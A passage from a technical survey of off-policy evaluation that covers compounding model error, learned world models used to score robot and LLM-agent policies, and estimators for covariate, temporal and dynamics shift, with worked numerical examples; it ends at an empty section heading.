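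The squared error is a sensible criterion if the environment is nearly deterministic and the value function is smooth. If $\hat V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a prediction that misses the next state by 0.01 changes the next value by at most $0.01L$. But $L$ depends on how the system responds to small differences. Suppose each step under the target policy multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most $\eta$. A model that misses by $\epsilon$ at every step is then off by at most

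$$\epsilon\,(1+\eta+\eta^2+\dots+\eta^{n-1})$$

after $n$ steps. For $\eta=0.9$ the total never exceeds $10\epsilon$, because the system corrects most of each earlier mistake. For $\eta=1$ it is $50\epsilon$ after 50 steps, and for $\eta=1.1$ it is about $1{,}164\epsilon$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) established the central role of this growth factor, known as the Lipschitz constant, for errors in multi-step predictions and values.

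Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a bound on the value error for deterministic systems. With exact rewards, it is

$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\eta)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \eta=L_f(1+L_\pi),$$

where $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. The bound requires $\gamma\eta<1$. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $L_r(1+L_\pi)=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$. The limit is then 0.91 for $\eta=0.9$, 9.9 for $\eta=1$ and 990 for $\eta=1.01$, and there is no limit for $\eta=1.02$. The same one-step error can therefore be harmless in a stable system and too large in a slightly unstable one. A more erratic target policy also increases $\eta$, even if it visits the same states.

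Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 simulated configurations. It held in every one and was nearly exact in a few, but at the median it was 29 times the true error on one benchmark and 286 times on the other. Their $\epsilon$ is the largest error over all states and actions, so the bound avoids the problem of policy shift by assuming the model is accurate everywhere. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar bound that uses the learned model's growth factor instead of the real system's, and an analyst can examine the learned model's factor directly. But forcing a model to be stable when the real system is not will increase its one-step error.

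Another way to limit the accumulation of errors is to predict several steps at once. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train a model that takes a state and a sequence of actions and predicts the outcome without using its own predictions as inputs. They report better value estimates and action choices than with one-step models. Luo and colleagues caution that the relationship over many steps can be harder to learn. Under policy shift, the log must also contain action sequences like the target policy's, which can be far rarer than the individual actions.

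Jiang proves a related result for models trained to predict the rewards of whole action sequences, as in the game-playing system MuZero. Even in a deterministic environment where no occupancy ratio exceeds 2, the amount of data needed to reject a wrong model can grow exponentially with the horizon. In random environments, a wrong model can have a lower loss than the correct one even with unlimited data. Suppose half of patients respond only to drug L and half only to drug R, doctors choose between the drugs at random, and a test reveals the patient's type before treatment. A correct model that simulates a patient's type at random predicts the wrong outcome half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model in which every patient has a 50 percent chance of responding to either drug has an error of 0.25. But this model predicts a 50 percent success rate for a policy that uses the test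 to choose the drug, when the true rate is 100 percent.

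## Learned simulators tested on unfamiliar policies

Bounds on simulation error depend on a model's accuracy on the states and actions that the target policy visits, which an analyst usually cannot measure. Robotics researchers can test this accuracy directly by running the same policy in a learned simulator and then either on a real robot or in a conventional physics simulator, and comparing the success rates. Their learned simulators generate video and are usually called *world models*. Because the laws of physics are the same for every policy, a world model trained on recordings from many robots and tasks could in principle evaluate policies that supplied none of its data.

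An evaluation starts with a camera image of the scene and an instruction. The policy chooses a few arm movements, the world model generates the video frames that should follow, and the policy chooses its next movements based on those frames. At the end, a person or a vision-language model (an AI model that answers questions about images) judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. The policy's estimated value is the share of videos judged successful.

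Some studies leave out this feedback loop by recording the actions a policy chose in a real run and generating a video for that fixed sequence. This replay is an easier test because the recorded actions contain clues about the real outcome. For example, a robot that drops a cup may reach down again, while one that still holds it moves on. Strictly speaking, replay isn't offline policy evaluation, because someone has to run the target policy to record its actions.

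### Adding noise to a familiar policy

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested a world model later named WorldGym. Its training data included recordings from nine kinds of robot and runs of the policy OpenVLA in LIBERO, a physics simulator of household manipulation tasks, so OpenVLA was one of the behaviour policies. The researchers ran OpenVLA in the world model, first unchanged and then with increasing random noise added to its actions. The vision-language model GPT-4o judged the videos.

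| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Estimate from the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four task groups | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| OpenVLA with noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The estimates for the unchanged policy were too low in all four task groups, while those for the noisy versions were too high. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the world model still ranked the three noisy policies correctly, but this is weak evidence because a random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six, and two of the true success rates, 0.09 and 0.06, are too close to distinguish.

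The ranking is also wrong once the unchanged policy is included. The lightest noise reduced the true success rate by 58 percentage points, yet the estimate rose from 0.42 to 0.50. That rise is well within sampling error (the standard error of the 0.50 is 0.15), but a simulator suitable for choosing between policies should have shown a large fall.

The overestimate shrank as the noise increased, plausibly because a slightly noisy arm still makes roughly the right movements, while a very noisy one rarely produces anything that looks like success. GPT-4o is probably not the main cause, because it seldom mistook failures for successes in videos from LIBERO and a real robot. The world model also reproduced arm movements well, even for action sequences missing from its training data. Its visible mistakes occurred when the robot handled objects, which sometimes vanished or turned into something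 else. The researchers suggest that the recordings contain far fewer frames of contact than of ordinary arm movement.

### Why the estimates tend to be too high

Most robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations. In such data, an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes near it. A model can fit the data well by learning this pattern, without learning exactly where the fingers have to be.

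Suppose that 95 percent of logged grasps are well aligned and lift the object, while 5 percent are slightly off and miss. A model that cannot distinguish the two predicts a lift 95 percent of the time, which is correct on average for the log. If the target policy is slightly off in half its grasps, the model still predicts 95 percent, but the true rate is 50 percent. For a task that requires three successful grasps in a row, the model predicts a success rate of 86 percent, but the true rate is 12.5 percent. Correcting this error requires more near misses in the log, rather than more successful demonstrations.

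*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, by Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), contains evidence of this bias. The researchers gave six existing models the actions from 100 held-out demonstrations and 100 failed runs. They then used a separate network to infer the robot's actions from each generated video, and compared these with the actions the model had received. All six models followed the actions less accurately in the failed runs. For the most accurate model, the error rose from 0.45 on the demonstrations to 0.71 on the failed runs. The failed runs came from a different collection, which may explain part of the gap.

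### Training on failures that nobody recorded

Because recordings of failures are scarce, two projects from 2026 made artificial ones by altering successful action sequences. Tu and colleagues made the gripper reopen too early, stay closed when it should release, or move to a slightly different place. No video exists of what would have happened next, so their world model generates four candidate videos. The model receives higher rewards for videos in which the robot follows the altered actions and nothing physically impossible happens, such as a released cup hanging in the air. A failed task does not lower the reward.

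The resulting model was tested on six general-purpose policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies in the real world. Each policy had attempted the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The estimated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.41 percentage points.

This result is far better than WorldGym's, but the test replayed recorded actions. With only six policies, the usual 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.84 to 0.998. The study also does not show that failure training caused the accuracy, because the policy test included neither a rival model nor the same model before failure training. In the action-following test, failure training lowered the model's error on failed runs from 0.376 to 0.336. The best rival's error was 0.71, so most of the model's advantage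 on that test came from other sources, such as its use of videos of human hands.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) alters the end point of a recorded arm movement and scores the generated videos with a network trained on human labels of visible defects. On 160 altered sequences, this training reduced the share of videos with implausible interactions from 48 to 6 percent. The researchers then replayed 240 runs from RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots. The runs covered four policies, three tasks and two sets of surface textures, with ten scenes for each combination. Human judges did not know which world model had produced each video.

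| Result | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that appeared as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes that appeared as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Average absolute error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average error, counting direction | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |

The reduction from 12.92 to 7.08 points may come partly from differences in data or architecture, because the two figures are from separate systems. Ctrl-World is an earlier world model from another group, and DreamTrue's ordinary training data also included RoboTwin recordings. Li and colleagues did not run this test on DreamTrue before its failure training.

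DreamTrue got 23 outcomes wrong, but its average error is 0.42 points because the 12 false successes and 11 false failures almost cancel. Its predictions are therefore acceptable for estimating an overall success rate, but not for deciding whether a robot will succeed in a particular scene.

### What a correlation across policies leaves out

Results were much worse when policies had to act on generated video. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models with five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks, running each policy 50 times per task. It calculated the correlation between estimated and true success rates for each task, then averaged over tasks. The best model reached 0.597, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Rerunning the policies in RoboTwin itself gave 0.942, so chance variation between runs explains little of the disagreement.

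Ctrl-World had a correlation of 0.173 in this test and 0.860 in the DreamTrue study. Both used RoboTwin, but the policies and tasks differed, and the DreamTrue study replayed recorded actions. The DreamTrue study also calculated a single correlation over all tasks, policies and textures, which can be high merely because the simulator distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose two policies succeed 80 and 90 percent of the time on an easy task, and 10 and 20 percent on a hard one. If a simulator estimates 90 and 80 percent for the easy task and 20 and 10 percent for the hard one, it ranks the policies wrongly on both tasks, but the correlation over all four results is still 0.96.

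A correlation can also be perfect when every estimate is 30 points too high, so a policy that fails most of the time may look ready for use. Correcting the estimates by a constant works only if new policies have the same error as the old ones. In the WorldGym study, the estimate for the unchanged policy was 24 points too low. Adding 24 points to the estimate for the lightly noisy version would have given 74 percent, when the true rate was 9 percent. For the same reason, a good correlation over one set of policies does little to guarantee an accurate estimate for a policy that handles objects differently from all of them.

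A learned simulator can match a policy's real success rate and still misrepresent why the policy fails. Zhang and colleagues labelled the stage at which each failed run went wrong, such as grasping or placing, and compared how often each policy failed at each stage. The average correlations for the seven world models were between −0.12 and 0.10, compared with 0.903 when RoboTwin was rerun. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 percent of its real runs and while placing it in 16 percent. In one world model, these figures were 6 and 46 percent, so a developer relying on that model would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

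The researchers also looked for small scene changes that sharply altered a policy's success rate. They found 60 pairs of nearby conditions and remeasured the true rates with new random seeds, so that lucky runs during the search would not exaggerate the differences. In 400 of 420 comparisons, a world model underestimated the size of the change. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Two world models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an increase.

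### Simulating text environments for language-model agents

The same approach can evaluate language-model agents, which act by writing commands and reading the replies. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator called ADWM and tests it in text environments for question answering with search, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. Each logged step contains the observation, the agent's response, the command actually executed, the reward and whether the episode ended. The log records how each command affected what the agent saw next, which a log of single text responses does not.

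The software sometimes changes invalid commands, so the command it executes can differ from the agent's response. In one household task, an agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." and the software executed "go to cabinet 1". ADWM trains on the executed command because that command produced the next observation.

ADWM compresses each observation into 64 numbers. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise from random numbers, produces the 64 numbers for the next observation. An adapter converts them into a form that the target agent can read, the agent chooses a command, and the cycle repeats for up to 30 steps. Given the history $h_t$ and the latest action $a_t$, the simulator aims to draw the next observation $o_{t+1}$ with probability proportional to

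$$p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)\;p(a_t\mid o_{t+1},h_t)^{\omega}\;C(o_{t+1})^{\eta}.$$

The first factor favours observations that are plausible after the history, and the second favours those that fit the action just taken. The factor $C$ steers the simulation towards the target policy by giving more weight to continuations whose actions the target agent would be likely to take. The exponents $\omega$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the last two factors.

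The real environment doesn't steer outcomes this way. After an agent clicks a link, the next page doesn't depend on which agent will read it. The target policy already influences the simulation by choosing the actions. Suppose a click leads to page X or page Y with equal probability, and the agent takes one more action there. On page X, the logging and target agents always choose the same action, while on page Y the target agent chooses each of two actions half the time. With full steering, $C$ is 1 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the simulator shows page X two-thirds of the time instead of half. If success is more likely after page X, the estimated value is too high.

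Steering improved the rankings in some tests, perhaps by offsetting other errors in the model. Without it, the rank correlation on the shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30. Across six comparisons, the full system's rank correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. Weighted importance sampling was next best at 0.48.

In the 25 cases with published values, the estimates were too high by 0.47 on average. The true values ranged from 0 to 0.25, and the estimates from 0.36 to 0.79. The success rate in the log, between 3.5 and 12.5 percent, was closer to the true value in every case, though it could not have been used to rank the policies. Replacing all of one household agent's actions with random ones reduced its true value from 0.25 to zero but lowered the estimate only from 0.79 to 0.78.

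The training procedure probably contributed to these overestimates. Liu and colleagues repeated successful episodes five times in the training data. For the household tasks, they also weighted rare successes so heavily that a reward predictor with no useful information would predict about 0.5. Their published algorithm also takes the highest score at any step as the value of a simulated episode, and the maximum of several noisy scores tends to be too high. A shortage of failures cannot explain the overestimates, because the logs were mostly failures.

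Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. The researchers compared versions of the model from different points in training and found no consistent relationship between prediction loss on held-out data and error in the estimated value.

### Whether the tests vary the distance from the training data

A study can measure how policy shift affects a simulator only if it varies how far the target policy is from the training data. Most of these studies vary only the policies, tasks or scenes.

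| Study | What varies | Does the policy act on generated observations? | Distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | Noise added to one policy | Yes | Three noise levels, with no measured distance |
| Tu and colleagues | Six policies | No | Not varied separately |
| Li and colleagues | Policies, tasks and textures | No | Not varied separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Policies, tasks and object placement or size | Yes | Not varied separately |
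| Liu and colleagues | Mainly the share of random actions | Yes | Five levels, with importance weights reported for one |

The shift in the ADWM study was large. When half the actions were random, the natural logarithms of the trajectory weights reached magnitudes of 18 to 35, depending on the task. A logarithm of 35 corresponds to a weight of about $10^{15}$.

However, adding random actions makes a policy worse as well as changing its distance from the data, so an estimator can rank the policies well just by giving lower values to more random ones. In the ADWM study, the formula for one version of fitted Q-evaluation made the estimate fall linearly as the share of random actions rose. This version achieved a rank correlation of about 0.9 in every setting, higher than ADWM's average. The researchers recognised this as an artefact and corrected it for their main comparison, but the result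 shows that a high rank correlation proves little in this design.

A cleaner experiment would keep the target policy fixed and train several simulators on logs of equal size that contain different amounts of data from policies similar to it. The true value would then be the same throughout, so systematic differences between the estimates would come from the training data.

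## Changes in the population or the environment

A hospital can keep its treatment rule unchanged and still get different results because its patients are older or an infection has become resistant to a drug. Since the rule is unchanged, the target policy equals the behaviour policy and every action weight is 1, so reweighting by action probabilities returns the log's average reward. To correct the estimate, an analyst needs information from outside the log. If only the mix of patients has changed, a sample of the new patients' contexts is enough. If outcomes or transitions have also changed, the analyst needs outcome data from the new setting or must assume a limit on the size of the change.

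### A new population with the same outcomes

Kato and colleagues study one-step decisions with two sets of data. One is an ordinary log of $n$ contexts, actions and rewards. The other is a list of $m$ contexts from the target population without actions or rewards, such as the ages and diagnoses of patients at a hospital that has not yet adopted the policy. Each logged record then has two weights. The policy weight $w(s,a)$ is the usual ratio of action probabilities, and the population weight corrects the mix of contexts:

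$$u(s)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{log}}(s)}.$$

Kato and colleagues derive the efficiency bound for this problem, which is the smallest large-sample mean squared error that a well-behaved estimator can reach without assuming a particular form for the outcomes. In terms of the two sample sizes, it is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[u^2w^2\sigma^2(s,a)\big]+\frac1m\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{new}}\big[Q(s,\pi)\big],$$

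where $\sigma^2(s,a)$ is the variance of the reward for a given context and action, and $Q(s,\pi)$ is the target policy's mean reward in context $s$. The first term is the noise in the logged outcomes, which both weights amplify. The second comes from chance differences between the $m$ sampled contexts and the whole target population. Knowing the behaviour policy exactly does not lower the bound.

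For example, suppose two groups of patients make up 80 and 20 percent of the log but 20 and 80 percent of the target population. The population weights are 0.25 and 4, and their mean square is $0.8\times0.25^2+0.2\times4^2=3.25$. The policies are those of the running example, with a mean squared policy weight of 2.78. In group 1, both actions succeed 70 percent of the time. In group 2, action 1 succeeds 30 percent of the time and action 2 succeeds 70 percent. The outcome variance is 0.21 for both actions in both groups, so the first term of the bound is $3.25\times2.78\times0.21/n$. Policy shift and covariate shift together multiply the variance from outcome noise by about nine, so 9,000 logged records give about the same precision as 1,000 outcomes collected under the target policy in the target population.

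The target policy succeeds 70 percent of the time in group 1 and 50 percent in group 2, so its value is 0.66 in the logged population and 0.54 in the new one. With 1,000 logged records, the bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0436 for 1,000 new contexts and 0.0443 for 100. A small sample of new contexts is therefore enough here if the analyst can estimate the population weights well from it.

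The two factors multiply in this example because the policies differ equally in both groups and the outcome variance is constant. If the policies differ in only one group, it matters which one:

| Where the policies differ | Actual noise multiplier | Product of the two mean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Group 1 only | 3.34 | 7.87 |
| Group 2 only | 8.94 | 4.41 |

A difference in group 2 is more harmful because its records already have large population weights. Measuring the two shifts separately and multiplying the results can therefore give an answer that is too high or too low. Differences in outcome variance have a similar effect. If outcomes in group 2 hardly varied, the large weights there would add little noise.

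The estimator that Kato and colleagues propose uses the log to correct a fitted value function and the new contexts to average it:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat u(s_i)\,\hat w(s_i,a_i)\{r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\}+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\hat Q(z_j,\pi),$$

where $z_j$ are the contexts from the target population. They split both data sets into parts and apply the functions learned on some parts to the remaining one. The estimator reaches the efficiency bound if the errors in the combined weight and in the value function both shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

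It is also doubly robust, with the product $\hat u\hat w$ in place of the ordinary weight. Double robustness offers less protection under covariate shift than in the ordinary problem, because the population weights must be estimated from data even in a randomised trial. When the population stays the same, a randomised trial guarantees a correct estimate because the policy weights are known exactly.

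The method also requires the populations to overlap, so an analyst cannot use a log of adult patients to evaluate a policy for a children's hospital.

### When outcomes differ too

The other condition is that outcomes depend on context and action in the same way in both populations. This can fail when a variable that affects the outcome is not recorded. Suppose a drug cures 80 percent of patients with an ordinary infection and 30 percent of those with a resistant one, and the records do not show which kind a patient has. At every recorded age and severity, 10 percent of logged patients have the resistant kind, compared with 50 percent of patients in the target population. The drug then cures 75 percent of patients in the log and 55 percent in the target population. However large the two samples are, the estimate converges to 75 percent, because weighting patients by their recorded contexts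 cannot adjust for the kind of infection.

The bias of 20 percentage points is the difference in the shares of resistant infections (40 points) times the difference in cure rates (0.5). The new contexts come without outcomes, so an analyst cannot detect the bias from them. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of data and adds a sensitivity analysis for cases where outcomes change as well. In the drug example, an analyst who was confident that the shares differed by at most 20 points could conclude that the bias was at most 10 points.

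Some outcomes from the target population allow a better correction. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* combines a small log from the target hospital with logs from similar hospitals, which may have used treatments that the target hospital never tried. Pooling the logs would ignore the differences between hospitals. The paper's estimator, COPE, starts from a model's prediction for the target hospital and corrects it using the model's average error at the similar hospitals.

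Suppose a new drug works for 50 percent of patients at the target hospital and 60 percent at another one, and the model predicts 60 and 70 percent. The model's error at the other hospital is 10 points, and subtracting it from the 60 percent predicted for the target hospital gives the correct 50 percent. COPE is therefore unbiased if the model predicts the differences between hospitals correctly, even if its predictions for each hospital are wrong. (This follows from the bias theorem. The estimator's printed formula instead subtracts the target hospital's prediction at every hospital, so the model cancels out of the average estimate and the differences between hospitals remain as bias.) But if the target hospital has never used the drug, there are no data on how the drug's results there would differ from those elsewhere, and the model's estimate of the difference has to come from data on other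 drugs.

### Logs that change over time

Evaluating a policy for next month poses a similar problem. The log contains no records from next month, so if time is part of the context, the population weight does not exist. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* replaces exact time with features that recur, such as the day of the week. To evaluate a policy for a future Saturday, its estimator, OPFV, applies importance weights only to records from past Saturdays and uses a reward model to predict how the target Saturday will differ from them.

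The bias is the average error in that prediction. If the mean reward falls by 0.05 between the logged Saturdays and the target Saturday, but the model predicts a fall of 0.02, the estimate is 0.03 too high. As written, the formula also requires the mix of contexts to stay the same over time. More specific features make the remaining change smaller but leave fewer records. If the log covers whole years evenly, using only Saturdays multiplies the mean squared weight by 7, and using only Saturdays in December multiplies it by about 82.

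An older method, Prognosticator, estimates the policy's value separately for each past period and extends the trend with a regression. Short periods make the separate estimates noisy, and long ones leave few points for fitting the trend. Both methods depend on some past pattern continuing.

Many new methods still assume that the population and environment do not change. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) lets an analyst monitor evidence on several policies as it arrives and stop at any time, but it requires each policy's value to stay constant. The paper notes that this assumption can fail if the mix of people who respond changes, or if a treatment's effect fades as its novelty wears off.

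### Worst-case evaluation

When nobody knows how the new setting will differ, an analyst can calculate the lowest value that the policy could have under any change up to a given size. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) introduced this approach to policy evaluation. Let $P$ be the distribution of contexts and rewards that the target policy would produce in the logged setting. The worst-case value with radius $\delta$ is

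$$V_\delta(\pi)=\min_{P':\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[r]=\sup_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-r/\alpha}\big]-\alpha\delta\Big\}.$$

The set of distributions within the radius is called an *uncertainty set* or *ball*. The right-hand side replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over the single number $\alpha$. Its expectation is an ordinary policy value with $e^{-r/\alpha}$ in place of the reward, so importance weighting can estimate it from the log. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022) gives a doubly robust version of this estimator for logs with an unknown behaviour policy.

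The radius is the largest divergence from the logged setting that the analyst wants to guard against. In the two-group example, the target policy succeeds 66 percent of the time in the logged population. A ball of radius 0.054 includes changes that lower this rate to 50 percent. The actual change in the mix of groups has a KL divergence of 0.83, so the radius must be at least 0.83 to include it. But a ball of that radius also includes a setting where the policy succeeds only 5 percent of the time, although the true rate in the new population is 54 percent.

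The worst-case value is as low as 5 percent because the ball allows outcomes to change as well as the mix of patients. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) allows only the distribution of contexts to change, which here is the mix of patients. With the same radius of 0.83, the worst possible mix is 20 percent from group 1 and 80 percent from group 2, and the worst-case value is 54 percent. The two values differ only because of what the analyst assumes can change. The narrower ball gives no protection if treatment effects differ between the populations.

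Mandal used worst-case values to choose policies rather than to evaluate a fixed one. In a test modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, he trained policies on one mix of counties and tested them on another. When the mix changed, policies chosen for their worst-case value did better than those chosen for their average value. They remained competitive when the mix stayed the same.

The choice of distance determines which changes the ball contains. If a rare group grows from 1 to 10 percent of patients, the KL divergence is 0.144 and the chi-square divergence is 0.82. If a common group grows from 50 to 76 percent, the KL divergence is almost the same, at 0.142, but the chi-square divergence is only 0.27. A chi-square ball of radius 0.3 therefore includes the growth in the common group but not in the rare one, while a KL ball of radius 0.15 includes both. Chi-square balls are easier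 to interpret in one respect, because unless the radius $\rho$ is large, the worst-case mean is the ordinary mean minus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$.

Both divergences are infinite when support is missing. If every logged patient is 60 years old and every patient at a new hospital is 61, neither kind of ball includes the new hospital. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) uses Wasserstein balls for this reason. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of one year includes the new hospital if its patients are otherwise the same. If the policy's mean reward falls by at most 0.01 per year of age, the worst-case value is at most 0.01 below the ordinary one. Wasserstein balls generally take more computation than divergence balls.

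### Whether the radius is arbitrary

A common objection is that the answer depends on a radius nobody knows. A small radius gives false reassurance, and a large one makes every policy look useless. Choosing the radius statistically does not answer this objection, because such a radius accounts only for sampling error. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a radius large enough for the ball around the observed data to contain the distribution that produced them with, say, 95 percent probability. This radius shrinks as the log grows, while the difference between the log and the new setting stays the same. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) adds that such a radius is safe but can be pessimistic when the data have many dimensions.

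Another option is to calibrate the radius on held-out data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a range of radii and checks how often the worst-case bound for each radius holds on held-out batches. If no bound holds often enough, it doubles the largest radius until one does. For policy evaluation, the held-out batches would have to differ from the rest of the log in the way that deployment will. Holding out a whole hospital or a later year might achieve this, but holding out a random tenth of one hospital's records would not. The radius then reflects differences that have occurred, though the next hospital may be more unusual than any in the log.

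In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) have the analyst set the lowest acceptable performance and calculate the smallest shift that would cause it. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example needs a success rate of at least 50 percent. If outcomes can change, a KL divergence of 0.054 is enough to lower the rate to 50 percent. If only the mix of groups can change, the rate falls that far only when every patient belongs to group 2. This is a divergence of 1.61, but a hospital can discuss it as a change in its patients without knowing what a KL divergence is.

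*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers measures of the smallest harmful shift more intuitive than worst-case values because they do not need a radius chosen in advance. Someone still has to judge whether that shift is plausible, and its size depends on the choice of distance. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) allows both changes in the mix of cases and changes to the cases themselves, but the analyst has to decide how much each kind counts. Finding the smallest harmful shift is probably the most useful of the approaches, since it gives the people who know the new setting something specific to judge. However, Namkoong and colleagues show that measuring stability against large losses takes more data.

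### Changes in dynamics

Over many steps, a small change in the transitions can matter more than a large change in the starting population. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. Its chance of breaking at each step is 1 percent in the logging environment and 2 percent in the new one. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same policy is worth 50.3 in the first environment and 33.6 in the second. As the log grows, importance weighting, fitted Q-evaluation and a learned model can all converge to 50.3, and their confidence intervals can narrow around that value even though it is wrong for the new environment.

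Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *DARA*, prove that under dynamics shift the value update computed from the log differs from the correct one for some state-action pairs. Fitted Q-evaluation then solves the wrong equation. Their remedy, which they designed for learning policies, needs a modest log from the new environment. It lowers the reward for transitions that are likely in the old environment but unlikely in the new one. (Their definition of dynamics shift compares the frequencies in a log with the new environment's probabilities, so it would also count ordinary sampling error. They avoid this by assuming deterministic transitions.)

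Error bounds show the same limit on what data can do. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* estimates transition probabilities from logs in which the distribution of states may drift over time. This drift is harmless in itself if the transition rule stays the same. If the rule changes at deployment, the error in the value is at most about

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_n+h+\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\nu_\star)},$$

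where $R$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_n$ is the estimation error, $h$ measures the difference between the old and new transition probabilities, and $\nu$ and $\nu_\star$ are the long-run distributions of the data before and after the change. Only $\epsilon_n$ shrinks with more data. (The published bound omits the square root, but it then fails for small errors. A small error in a transition probability changes the value roughly in proportion, while the squared Hellinger distance used in the bound changes only with the square of the error.) With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=1$, the factor in front is 28,000, so the bound is useful for its structure and not for its size.

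*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives a more precise relation for environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known models. The difference in a policy's value between two such environments is at most proportional to the difference in their weights, and in some cases it reaches that bound. The method also needs a limit on the difference in advance, which the paper argues is unavoidable.

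### Value intervals from robust decision processes

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single transition distribution with a set of possible ones. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, allow the new probability $U$ of each next state to differ from the logged probability $P$ by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

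$$\frac1\Lambda\le\frac{U(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,a)}\le\Lambda.$$

The lowest value consistent with this limit satisfies

$$Q^-(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\left\{\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau[v(s')]\right\},\qquad \tau=\frac1{1+\Lambda}.$$

Here $v(s')=Q^-(s',\pi)$, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau$, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average over the worst fraction $\tau$ of next states. Both averages use the logged transition probabilities, so the log is enough to estimate them. Averaging over the best fraction instead gives the highest possible value.

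With $\Lambda=2$, the worst third of the machine's next states includes all the breakdowns, and the formula is equivalent to raising the breakdown probability from 1 to 2 percent. The highest value corresponds to a breakdown probability of 0.5 percent. The interval runs from 33.6 to 66.9, and the true value in the new environment is exactly at its lower end. With $\Lambda=1.5$, the lower end would be 40.2 and the interval would not contain the true value. More data can make the estimates of the interval's ends more precise, but only a stronger assumption about $\Lambda$ makes the interval itself narrower.

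Estimating the interval can be hard even if the target policy collected the log. In the worst-case environment, the machine spends 66 percent of discounted time broken, compared with 50 percent in the logging environment. In larger problems, the worst-case environment may lead mostly to states that are rare in the log. Bennett and colleagues therefore combine the worst-case value function with an occupancy ratio for the worst-case environment, much as the doubly robust estimator does for ordinary evaluation. Their method gives confidence intervals for both ends of the interval. If some of the learned functions are wrong, the bounds may be too wide but remain valid.

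The set excludes next states that are impossible in the logging environment, so it cannot represent a new kind of breakdown. It also lets every state and action change for the worse at once, which keeps the calculation manageable but may be unrealistic.

A direct calculation of the worst case is still much more informative than a general bound. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how far the next state's expected value can fall when the transition distribution moves by a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.0002$ and values between 0 and 100, the limit is 1 per step, which adds up to 99 over all steps with $\gamma=0.99$. For the machine, the largest fall actually possible within the same radius is less than 5.

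### How robust policies fare under shift

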